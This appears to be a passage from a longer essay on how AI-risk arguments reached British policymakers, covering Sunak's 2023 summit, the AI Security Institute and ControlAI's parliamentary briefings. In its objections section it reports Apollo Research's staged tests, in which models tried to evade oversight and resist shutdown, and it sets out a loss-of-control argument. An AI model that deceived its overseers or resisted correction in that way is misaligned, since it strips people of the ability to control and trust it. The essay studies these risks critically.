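The change in mood could have causes other than lobbyists explaining their case better than the researchers did. R Street, a think tank that clearly prefers the later mood, compares hearings of two different committees, and Republicans won the Senate and the White House in between. Axios attributes the change to the White House's desire to see the AI companies succeed. Someone would have needed to ask the same senators and staffers the same questions two years apart to find out whether the explanations of 2023 had lost their effect. Orpheus doubted that the curiosity he met would last. He thought that staffers with a hundred priorities needed to hear an idea more than once, and he stayed in touch with several of those who cared most. When such a staffer leaves, though, the replacement may need the explanation from the beginning.

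## The British government in 2023: explanation at the top

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, created and funded a new AI body and called an international summit. A British prime minister can do this largely on his own authority, whereas a senator who accepts an argument about AI still has to win over colleagues. Sunak's case is useful for studying what happens when the listener already holds power, although much of what people told him was said in private.

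### From the white paper to the May meeting

The government set out its first position in a white paper on 29 March 2023. Rappler reported that under the plan, existing regulators would share the work of governing AI. The white paper mentioned existential risk (extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) only in passing, as a high-impact but low-probability event.

On 24 May, Sunak and his technology secretary, Chloe Smith, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The joint statement does not identify who raised existential threats. It was probably one of the three CEOs, since they all signed the CAIS statement six days later, but Sunak could equally have asked about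 the subject. The joint statement also endorsed the white paper's "agile" approach, so the meeting did not visibly change his view on regulation.

Two people with knowledge of the meeting told Time that Sunak invited the three men to a safety summit planned for November, and got each of them to agree to let the government test new models before release. If they are right, he was planning the summit before CAIS published its statement, so the statement can't have given him the idea, though it may have helped him win support for it. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" when he announced the summit in June, soon after the statement came out.

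### The advisers and Ian Hogarth

Some of the people around Sunak knew the arguments about AI risk well. Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's research agency ARIA and represented Sunak in preparing the summit, spoke that June at a London conference of the effective altruism movement, which studies how donations and careers can do the most good. Donors from the movement fund much of the research on AI risk. Clifford said most people in policy had never encountered arguments about it that everyone in the room would recognise. He encouraged the audience to join the government, and warned that hyping the apocalypse does not usually work on policymakers. His talk is good evidence of what he thought officials were missing, but not of what he told Sunak.

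In the summer of 2023, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, presented a paper at 10 Downing Street on regulating the most powerful AI models, including the idea of licensing them. By the think tank's account, the prime minister's special advisers on AI attended, along with senior officials from the technology department. Licensing did not become policy, despite this access to the prime minister's advisers.

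On 18 June the government announced that Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, would chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, which it had created in April with an initial £100 million. Also in April, Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times warning that the race to "God-like AI" could destroy the human race. Appointing him so soon afterwards suggests that people near the top of government already took the danger seriously, though nobody has shown that the essay persuaded Sunak. The taskforce was originally meant mostly to build up Britain's own AI capability, and safety became much more prominent once Hogarth arrived.

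Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the government's press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The government modelled the unit on its pandemic Vaccine Taskforce and gave him authority to make quick decisions. Unlike Orpheus in Washington, he did not depend on junior staffers to pass his argument up.

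By then the companies had promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. Time's *Ian Hogarth*, a profile from later in 2023, found it unclear whether Hogarth had secured that access.

### The risk papers, the speech and the summit

By September the government had renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce, where "frontier" means the most capable models. On 19 October, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak wanted the countries at the summit to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

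The government published papers on the risks a week later. One discussed misuse, harm to society and loss of control. Another, from the Government Office for Science, concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from a very capable and badly controlled future system, but added that many experts thought this very unlikely. These papers are better evidence of understanding inside government than the May statement, because they give reasons and report the disagreement. In seven months officials had gone from mentioning the risks in passing to giving a reasoned account of them. The papers don't show who taught the officials, or how much of this material Sunak read.

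Sunak gave his main speech on AI on 26 October. He said that in the most unlikely and extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he quoted the CAIS statement. He also said that people need not lose sleep over this, since some experts thought it would never happen. Britain would not rush to regulate, he said, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, he announced a permanent AI Safety Institute, so that companies would no longer be the only ones testing their own models.

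In the speech, Sunak took a public position on extinction risk, which few heads of government had done, though it is not known how likely he privately thought extinction was. He accepted much of the argument, but not the burden of proof that Bourgon and Russell wanted to put on developers. He saw ignorance about these systems as a reason to study them first.

At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". That was close to what Sunak had pressed for. Companies also agreed to give governments a role in testing models before release. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* saw some value in government testing, since companies might otherwise assess themselves out of public view, but warned that testing only for frontier risks could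 draw attention away from the wider uses of an audit.

### Other reasons Sunak might have moved

These events fit a prime minister who listened to an argument and became worried, but also one who wanted Britain to matter. The May statement described the country as "well placed to lead the international discussion", and in June Sunak was pitching London as a possible home for global AI regulation, according to Reuters' *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (2023). Ambition explains why Britain held a summit better than why the summit was about safety, though safety was an obvious choice because the United States had most of the leading companies and the European Union was already well advanced with a law.

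ChatGPT probably mattered more than any individual adviser. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said in 2023 that groups like his had petitioned the government for years, and that he wasn't sure they had got any better at it but thought the world had got worse. If much the same people made much the same case before and after ChatGPT, and ministers acted only afterwards, better explanation is unlikely to be why they acted. The earlier work may still have helped, because these groups had an account of the risks ready when ministers suddenly wanted one.

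Companies had their own reasons to welcome Sunak's approach. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, argued that talking about future "frontier" models makes the firms that build them indispensable to the discussion. Voluntary testing is also cheaper for a company than a licence. But the government had already chosen a light approach in March, so the May meeting cannot have caused it, though earlier lobbying might have. A government that only wanted to please the companies would also have been unlikely to choose Hogarth, who had called for them to slow down.

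I would put the most weight on public attention and ambition for the timing, and on the advisers for the content.

### The charge of capture

Critics thought the advisers had too much influence. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation published two days before the summit, alleged that conflicts of interest left an "elite group" at the centre of British AI strategy open to private influence. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and several other AI firms. Three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations, including CAIS, had received money from donors linked to effective altruism, and some of those donors had also backed leading AI companies. Later the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argued that concerns about existential risk had often overshadowed the material harms of corporate AI and drawn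 attention away from enforcing existing laws.

Some critics considered the danger imaginary. Another critic, Andrea Miotti, took it very seriously. Miotti, who was then at the AI safety firm Conjecture and later headed ControlAI, called the movement's closeness to the companies "a real regulatory capture story".

The government denied that effective altruism was steering its policy and said it cared about AI's benefits as well as its risks. Hogarth agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, replied that people in the movement had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections.

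That reply answers the claim that these people were working for the companies, but it is a weaker answer to the concern that the network was narrow. A minister who hears the same warning from a think tank, an adviser and an outside researcher will naturally count three independent opinions, when all three may have learned it from the same people and had the same funders. This doesn't make the warning false, and Bengio, whom the taskforce also recruited as an adviser, was an eminent scientist who had reached his own view. But ministers also needed to hear from informed sceptics, and shared funding is a good reason to disclose who pays whom.

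### An institute that briefs ministers itself

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Labour government that replaced Sunak's in July 2024 kept it and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests models and employs people who can explain the results to a minister without an outside group having to request a meeting. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

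By late 2026 the institute was advising its third prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Burnikell, published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI in 2023. That day Burnham told a committee of MPs that the institute believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Public records show this advice passing from experts to the prime minister to Parliament, but no such record exists for the meeting of May 2023. Burnham had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, but unlike Sunak that May, he could check what they told him against the work of his own testers.

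The institute's weakness is that it still depends on goodwill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the institute resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026, after the Trump administration had blocked access for testers outside the United States. Because a foreign government can shut it out, the institute may have little to tell ministers when they most need information.

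### Where the binding rules stand

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, no such law exists. MPs from three parties stated in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. They pointed out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a danger.

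Ministers sent mixed signals that autumn. A spokesperson warned against assuming that existing rules would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Soon afterwards, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Labour's conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A technology lawyer quoted in Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) thought Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material mostly risks a civil suit. Narayan's argument also misses the main problem, which is that companies train the most powerful models abroad and people in Britain use them anyway.

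On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that the announcement contained no new power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

A week later the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the same clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require tests if an energy company or data centre relies on their models. Jack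 Miller, whose firm monitors AI agents, argued in the opinion piece *Cyber security* that the amendment was too weak because it lets the government gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, while reports of near misses stay voluntary. Both readings could be right, because a power can cover many companies and still apply only after something has gone wrong. Under either reading, the amendment falls far short of a general duty to show that a model is safe before release.

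Smith argues against going further because Britain depends on foreign models and can't risk losing access to them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Such delays are a real drawback, but Britain had no frontier AI law during this period, so such a law can't have caused the British ones.

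The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a regulator separate from the institute. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the regulator's proposed powers, which include pausing high-risk training and prohibiting a model's deployment. Burnham has so far focused on an international agreement, which he hopes the G20 countries will sign in Manchester in November 2027. He has also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Sunak could create the taskforce without a vote in Parliament, but a binding law needs a government willing to give it parliamentary time and enough MPs and peers to pass it. Most MPs and peers were never in the meetings with Hogarth or the company heads.

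## ControlAI's meetings with British parliamentarians: how a one-to-one explanation works

In autumn 2024 ControlAI began asking MPs and peers for meetings, with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), her second account of the work, García Martínez counts 140 first briefings up to February 2026. She met a parliamentarian in 126 of them and only staffers in the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the total, peers 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. Her two accounts describe such meetings in unusual detail, but she leads the campaign and has reason to present it well.

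### Getting the meeting

At first García Martínez looked for parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI. This was slow and reached few people, so she began writing to parliamentarians she had no connection with. More of them accepted than she had expected. She thinks they valued a 45-minute briefing because neither they nor their few staff had time to learn the same things themselves.

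When people did not answer, she kept writing, hoping to be near the top of a full inbox at the right moment. She never reproached anyone for being slow. She says nobody got angry and some thanked her. But a parliamentarian irritated by the fifth email would probably just have ignored it, and she could not have known whether they were irritated or had never opened it.

Before a meeting, García Martínez reads what the parliamentarian has said about AI in Hansard, the searchable record of debates, and checks their role in Parliament and in their party. She found that how a meeting went depended more on whether the person had studied computer science, had worked on a related law, or had a child in the technology industry than on their party, which she had expected to matter a great deal. Knowing this background helps her judge where to start the explanation.

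García Martínez gives every party the same argument, because colleagues compare notes and would notice a different one. She changes how she links it to current politics. She wrote on LessWrong that with Labour members, she could point out that their own government had promised binding rules and ask them to see that it delivered.

She also learns how to pronounce names, and has secured meetings by greeting a parliamentarian by name in the lobby. She recommends wearing a suit and thinking about what to carry, having once seen security staff delay a visitor and his meeting over a can of chickpeas in his bag.

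### The opening in two versions

Suppose an adviser begins with "AI poses an extinction risk," and the MP asks, "How so?" The adviser now has to prove an extraordinary claim to someone she has just met, and García Martínez thinks an advocate from a campaign group lacks the standing to do this alone. She might reply that a superintelligence could escape its developers' control. But the MP has never heard the word "superintelligence," assumes that engineers program whatever an AI system does, and wonders why anyone would program one to escape. To answer that, the adviser has to go back and explain how AI systems are trained, and by then the MP may have decided that this is science fiction.

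In the version García Martínez recommends, the adviser first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called for action on extinction risk, and hands over the list of people who signed the CAIS statement. She explains who Hinton and Bengio are, points out Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and lets the MP read. Some parliamentarians notice a name they know ("Oh, there's even Bill Gates"), and some are uneasy that the people building the technology signed. The adviser admits that she felt the same and asked herself why they were concerned. By then the MP wants to know too, and the adviser can start to explain how developers make these systems.

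Both versions mention extinction in the first sentence, but in the second version the adviser claims only that certain people signed a statement, which the MP can check on the page. She relies on the signatories' greater authority instead of proving the claim herself. This is a fair way to get someone's attention, but it isn't evidence that the signatories are right. The list also leaves out everyone who declined to sign, so an MP who sees only the list won't learn that Ng, for example, saw no plausible path to extinction.

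The list is also ageing. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan behind ControlAI's campaign, says in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) that he shares it more than any other evidence, but that it is almost three years old and the signatories have been less explicit since.

### From the signatories to loss of control

How the adviser continues depends on the inferential distance, or how many steps the MP still has to take. García Martínez takes the idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who observed that people whose explanations fail have usually gone back one step when they needed to go back two or more. She has no fixed script, but her advice implies roughly this order:

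1. Developers train AI systems and do not write their behaviour line by line.
2. A system can therefore behave in ways that nobody chose, and inspecting its numbers reveals little about why.
3. Companies are building agents, which act on their own and do more than answer questions.
4. An agent with a goal may pursue it better by avoiding correction or shutdown.
5. A far more capable agent might succeed, and people would lose control of it.

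A listener who does not accept the first step of the explanation cannot follow the later ones. García Martínez says she sometimes met people who believed that an engineer must have programmed whatever an AI system does. On that view, a system that resists shutdown shows only that the company hired a bad engineer. She answers with the phrase "AI is grown, not built", which she takes from *The Compendium*, a long argument for concern about superintelligence by Connor Leahy, Alfour and others. Parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that AI systems can deceive their users or resist shutdown without an engineer having programmed them to.

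For the later steps she relies on official sources and published tests. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and a Labour MP risks little by agreeing with a Labour minister. She also brings newspaper articles, which parliamentarians ask to keep more often than not. To show that constituents care, she cites a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, in which 87% of people in Britain supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. The poll shows that people agree with the idea when asked, but not that it would affect their vote.

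She then compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, much as Russell did for the Senate, and argues that its developers should meet similar safety standards. García Martínez points out that an opponent must either think the existing standards are excessive or deny that AI is comparable. The second reply is more serious, because engineers know what load a bridge must carry and how to test for it, but there is no agreed test to show that an advanced AI model is safe. Requiring proof of safety could therefore amount to a ban on the most capable models. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence and would welcome that result, but an MP who had only agreed to something like drug testing might be surprised by it.

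The explanation has to fit into very little time. *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a crib for people meeting American legislators that draws on García Martínez's advice, divides up a half-hour meeting:

| Minutes | What the speaker does |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Thanks the legislator and establishes credibility |
| 2–7 | Shows who is concerned, with the list of signatories |
| 7–14 | Explains the main ideas, starting with "grown, not built" |
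| 14–22 | Describes possible solutions |
| 22–30 | Takes questions, makes the ask and requests introductions |

This leaves seven minutes for all five steps. It also puts the questions last, which is a mistake if the speaker doesn't yet know which step the listener will have trouble with. García Martínez asks about the parliamentarian's own concerns and listens, even if she later has to steer the conversation back.

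### Making the argument easy to repeat

A parliamentarian who takes a public position will have to defend it to colleagues, constituents and journalists, and can't do so by citing "a compelling pitch from nice people", as García Martínez puts it. She therefore keeps the argument short and replaces terms such as "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" with plain descriptions. A reader of her first account passed on similar advice from civil servants, which was to explain things as if to a 12-year-old and make one or at most two points.

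Some evidence suggests that supporters can repeat the message. In City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, supporters including the former defence secretary Des Browne argue that superintelligent AI could become "the most perilous technological development since nuclear weapons". The article also reports the complaint that governments are far behind even while senior figures in AI are "blowing the whistle", which is close to the adviser's opening. But repeating a point doesn't show that a supporter could answer a follow-up question, and someone like Browne may have held the view already.

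Short phrases also lose their qualifications as people pass them on. García Martínez quotes Amodei as saying on a podcast that "maybe" developers now understand 3% of how their systems work. *Meeting Cheat Sheet* drops the "maybe" and states that the creators understand about 3%. The number was always a figure of speech, since nobody has a unit for measuring such understanding.

García Martínez tries out new arguments on staffers. They have to summarise the subject for somebody else, so they ask more questions than parliamentarians do and admit when they are lost. She keeps about 80% of her explanation the same between meetings and experiments with the rest. With parliamentarians, she looks for smaller signs, such as when they write something down. Note-taking is ambiguous, because people also write down what they mean to check or dispute.

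García Martínez also puts some effort into her relationships with parliamentarians. At one short meeting that had started late, an MP offered to fetch coffee, and she declined because she could see the queue. Her colleague accepted, and the MP was gone for five minutes. García Martínez says the colleague later explained that visitors who have time only for their talking points look as if they will leave once they have what they want. She now accepts when an MP offers coffee. She also tells parliamentarians how sure she is of a claim and says when a question is outside her expertise, because so many people trying to influence them sound confident that confidence alone carries little weight.

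### The ask, and what happens afterwards

ControlAI ends the explanation by asking the parliamentarian to support its *Campaign Statement*. The statement first cites the CAIS warning. It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, with superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. About a third of the parliamentarians in the first account agreed to support it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* found the statement wordy and thought a hurried reader could miss the contrast between the two kinds of AI.

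ControlAI treats a public signature as a sign that a parliamentarian understands the issue and wants others to know it. Asking for a signature also gives the parliamentarian something to do. García Martínez learned to mention the request early after one parliamentarian stopped her halfway through and said, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Orpheus had encountered the same demand in Washington.

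The statement is much vaguer than ControlAI's policy. García Martínez describes an independent regulator that would license large computing facilities and the training of any model needing more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and would have the power to prohibit superintelligence. An MP can sign the statement without having heard of any of this, so a signature does not mean the MP supports licensing. The vagueness also makes the statement easier to sign and leaves room for compromise over the details. García Martínez advises advocates to know which parts of a proposal are essential, and not to lose the whole proposal over a minor one.

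According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI later drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. But an MP who asks what to do next can now read a specific proposal.

Before leaving a meeting, García Martínez tries to ask which colleagues might be interested. If she has trouble reaching one of them, she asks the parliamentarian she met for an introduction, since an email from a colleague is more likely to get a reply than one from a stranger. These introductions make later meetings easier to arrange, but they also change who attends, because supporters tend to introduce people who think as they do.

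Fewer people had a second meeting than "patient explanation" would suggest. She held "over 150" meetings, 140 of them first briefings, so probably little more than ten were follow-ups. There may have been a good deal of contact by email and in corridors, but for most parliamentarians ControlAI's explanation seems to have been a single conversation.

### Objections, and how well the answers hold

Some parliamentarians see company heads among the signatories and object that they are hyping their product to attract investors. García Martínez calls this a fair concern. She replies that Hinton and Bengio give the same warning, that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in equity to speak out. This is a good answer to the charge that the warning is only marketing, but it doesn't show that the warning is correct, because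 someone who gives up money can be sincere and mistaken. Some of the employees also resigned because they no longer trusted their employer, which someone can do without expecting extinction.

*Meeting Cheat Sheet* offers a weaker answer, that companies seeking investment would play the risks down. This is far from obvious, because a warning can also advertise how powerful a product is. The objection also reveals a problem with the opening. The company heads' names surprise people most, but once someone doubts their motives, the adviser has to rely on the scientists instead.

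When people think chatbots are good only for recipes, García Martínez gives them real examples of worrying behaviour. She jokes that one robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished pitch. A backflip shows that machines are improving, but it has no bearing on whether people can control them. A better example, which she often uses, is a 2024 paper by Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They gave models a goal, let them discover that their operators wanted something else, and found that some tried to evade oversight. The test was staged, so it shows that models can behave this way, not that they normally do. The headline of the Times article she brings along, "'Scheming' ChatGPT tried to stop itself from being shut down", doesn't mention the staging, so an honest adviser has to explain it.

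Her suggested reply to the parliamentarian who trusted a company's board to stop a dangerous project is to ask whether boards always work perfectly. Almost nobody will say yes, but regulators don't work perfectly either, so the question doesn't settle whether to rely on boards. Asking whom a board serves would be more convincing. British company directors have a duty to promote the success of the company, while most of the harm from an uncontrolled AI system would fall on people outside it. A board may also fear that if it stops, a competitor will go ahead.

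*Meeting Cheat Sheet* uses OpenAI as its example here and claims that the board "tried to slow down" and lost within days. But when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with it. It did not cite a dangerous project. He was back within a week. The episode is decent evidence that a board can lose a dispute with staff and investors, but not that this board tried to stop anything dangerous.

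Others are defeatist, and ask how governments could manage something as powerful as AI when they can't even keep videos of suicides off the internet. "Exactly," García Martínez answers, arguing that the time to act is now because nobody can uninvent a technology after its release. This is a reason to regulate early, but it doesn't show that governments can regulate at all. Her examples of medicines and aircraft answer that doubt better, because governments do stop companies from selling those before they have passed tests. A ban on training a model would also involve a handful of companies with enormous data centres, which are easier to find than millions of people uploading videos. The ban would be harder to enforce if training became much cheaper.

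Another misconception is that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. García Martínez replies that it only has to conclude, correctly, that doing what its developer intends is not the best way to reach its own long-term goals. That is right, and a chess program likewise sets traps without feeling anything. But the answer assumes that the system has long-term goals, and a sharp listener will ask where they come from. In the Apollo tests, the researchers supplied them. The adviser then has to go back to training and explain that it can produce goals nobody intended, but that experts disagree about how likely this is.

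China also comes up in the meetings. García Martínez believes that racing to build a technology nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable. The claim that this race is undesirable is persuasive to anyone who accepts the argument about loss of control, but showing that it is avoidable requires explaining how rivals would check on each other. *Meeting Cheat Sheet* cites the American–Soviet START treaty on nuclear arms and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These show that rivals can cooperate, but it helped that inspectors could count missiles and that industry had substitutes for the chemicals.

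The sheet's worst answer is to the objection that experts disagree. According to the sheet, they differ only over whether the risk is nearer 10% or 50%, which would make the lowest estimate 10%. Ng gave the Senate an illustrative estimate of one in ten million. If a legislator repeated the sheet's claim in a debate, anyone who had read Ng's statement could correct them, and the legislator would have good reason to distrust the next briefing. Following García Martínez's own advice to be open about how certain one is would have prevented this.

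### The dispute over directness

When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes believed them but kept the word, and more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. People who worry about AI still disagree about whether advocates should be so direct.

Alfour argues for telling politicians about extinction risk directly. He divides the work into getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and finding them something to do. He thinks persuasion is the easiest part. In his view, most legislators have never heard of superintelligence, and once they have, they care about extinction because they don't want to die. He believes most policy organisations treat persuasion as the hard part, and so they worry about respectability and the "Overton window",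 the range of ideas that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. He also argues that someone who believes in extinction risk but tells a politician only about milder problems is being dishonest.

Advocates also have a practical reason to talk about the harm that concerns them most. A legislator who worries about deepfakes has good reason to support a law on deepfakes, but no reason to restrict the training of a system that does not exist yet. ControlAI campaigned on deepfakes before it turned to superintelligence, and Alfour says it was hard to tell how much its earlier campaigns had contributed. One commenter on his post said the deepfake campaign used cherry-picked statistics, which Alfour disputed. Whoever is right, advocates who talk about a harm that is not their main concern will be tempted to exaggerate it.

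The best case for starting with nearer harms comes from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the founder of a technology company. It relies on a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest and public opinion. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing the participants were to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The founder concludes that people act on harms that are specific, local and immediate, and that politicians can ignore public concern until it threatens their seats.

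He or she also compares two campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London, while a small-town petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania gathered over 1,800 signatures. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the trial, because signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to a march, and people near the site were concerned about their own homes.

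The founder's historical example is better. After the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had been shown harmful material on Instagram, public anger helped produce the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than that kind of content. Parliament has since extended the Act to chatbots. Concern about children and AI companions might similarly lead to a law requiring independent testing of the most advanced models. The founder accepts that nobody has shown this would happen, and a law on companion chatbots could just as easily cover nothing else.

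These two cases conflict less than their tone suggests. The trial tested members of the public, and the founder grants that ControlAI's approach worked on parliamentarians. An MP in a private meeting has 45 minutes and can ask questions, while someone reading a leaflet may give it ten seconds. The founder also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. This weakens one of the main objections to speaking directly about existential risk, that it distracts people from existing problems.

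A commenter raised a harder objection for Alfour by distinguishing "fake" political actions from real ones. The commenter argued that attention and information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but that passing a law that costs companies a great deal of money requires persuading legislators of the whole view behind it. Alfour replied that the absence of such laws so far proves little, and that he wants a series of public actions, each harder than the last. He may be right, but the evidence that persuasion is easy comes mostly from the easiest of those actions.

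Much of the dispute is about the order of topics in a meeting. García Martínez mentions extinction almost at once, quoting other people, but explains how it might happen only after explaining how AI systems are trained. An adviser could instead begin with fraud or deepfakes, which many parliamentarians already know about, and work towards loss of control, but the meeting might end before they get there. Orpheus regretted giving loss of control so little emphasis.

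Neither side has compared the two openings on parliamentarians. ControlAI could have randomly assigned half of its 140 first briefings to open with the CAIS list and half with a nearer harm, then counted who signed in each group. With 70 meetings per group, it could have reliably detected only a gap of more than about 20 percentage points, but the staffers who said nobody would sign were predicting a gap at least that large.

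## What ControlAI's count of supporters shows

By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, according to an assessment of its British campaign by lgonza and a co-author. ControlAI had begun writing to parliamentarians in December 2024 and had held more than 160 meetings. About three of its 9 to 15 employees worked full time on briefing British politicians.

The statement mentions extinction only to note that eminent people have called for action on it, which is true. The rest is about superintelligence and binding regulation. An MP who finds extinction far-fetched could therefore sign it honestly. When lgonza and the co-author describe the statement as "recognising AI extinction risk", they read more into it than the wording requires.

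The names that ControlAI publishes largely support its count. In mid-May 2026 the list contained 120 different people: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures. The devolved figure matches lgonza's, and the Westminster total of 88 is five short of the 93 that lgonza reports, perhaps because some signatories did not want to appear on the website.

Growth seems to have slowed since then. ControlAI (2025) announced its 90th supporter, Lord Goldsmith, on 11 November 2025, an average of about eight a month from the start. It added 35 more by early May, or about six a month. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) gave the total as more than 125 at the end of July, and ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, still had "over 125" on 21 August. Because the figure is rounded, a number of new supporters could have joined without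 changing it, and by September ControlAI's supporters were also signing a more demanding letter about a ban.

### A third or a half?

By mid-May 2025, about a third of the parliamentarians García Martínez had briefed supported the statement. In March 2026, ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, put the share at about half in a LessWrong post under the name Andrea (2026). lgonza and the co-author give 48.5%.

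The later figures cover many more meetings, and lgonza's figure uses a stricter definition. It excludes politicians who already supported the campaign before their meeting and those who signed without one. This is the right choice, since existing supporters would otherwise count as successes for briefings that didn't persuade them. The stricter definition can't explain why the rate rose, because it counts fewer politicians as successes.

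The first 70 meetings produced about 23 signatures, a rate of one third, while all 160 produced about 78, or 48.5%. If nobody from the early group signed late, the other 90 meetings produced 55 signatures, a rate of about 61%. García Martínez may have become better at explaining, but the rising rate is weak evidence of it. Some early listeners probably signed months afterwards, once they had seen colleagues do so, and by the later meetings supporters were introducing her to people they expected to agree.

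### Signatures without a briefing

If the meetings produced 78 signatures, the other 47 of the 125 must have come some other way. The gap depends on what ControlAI counted as a meeting. By February 2026, García Martínez had held about ten repeat meetings, and 14 of her first briefings were with staffers only. Excluding those from the 160 meetings leaves about 136 politicians. If 48.5% of them signed, that accounts for 66 signatures and leaves 59 unexplained. ControlAI also says that it has briefed "over 150 parliamentarians", which counts people rather than meetings. At the same rate, about 52 signatures would be unexplained. On these counts, between 38% and 47% of the signatures did not result from a briefing.

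lgonza and the co-author explain some of them. ControlAI offers members of the public a tool for writing to their representatives, and its British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, which the two writers estimate produced five to ten signatures. Other politicians signed by email, or in person before the meeting had started. Some of these people must already have been worried. Lord Clement-Jones, for example, chaired a House of Lords committee on AI in 2017 and 2018, before ControlAI existed. Others may have decided by cue-taking, which means following a colleague who seems to know the subject better.

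Legislators cannot study every subject, so following a trusted colleague is often reasonable. But ControlAI treats a signature as a sign that the parliamentarian understands the issue, which is doubtful for someone who signed without a conversation. The list probably also attracts signatures by itself, since each new name makes signing less risky for the next person. If so, the early briefings led to more signatures than their own conversion rate suggests, but the later signatures are weaker evidence of understanding.

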